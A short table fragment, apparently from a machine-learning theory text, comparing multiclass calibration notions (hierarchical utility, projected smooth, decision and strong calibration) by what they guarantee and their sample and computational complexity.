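| Known payoffs on a tree of classes | Hierarchical utility calibration | Order 1/ε², times the logarithm of the number of combinations | Repeated for each combination |
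| The probability of any set of classes | Projected smooth calibration | k^(O(1/α)) | k^(O(1/α)) |
| Any loss table with up to K actions | Decision calibration | Polynomial in k, K and 1/ε | Not polynomial in k if the XOR assumption holds |
| Anything that depends on the vector alone | Strong calibration | Exponential in k in the worst case | At least as long as reading the sample |
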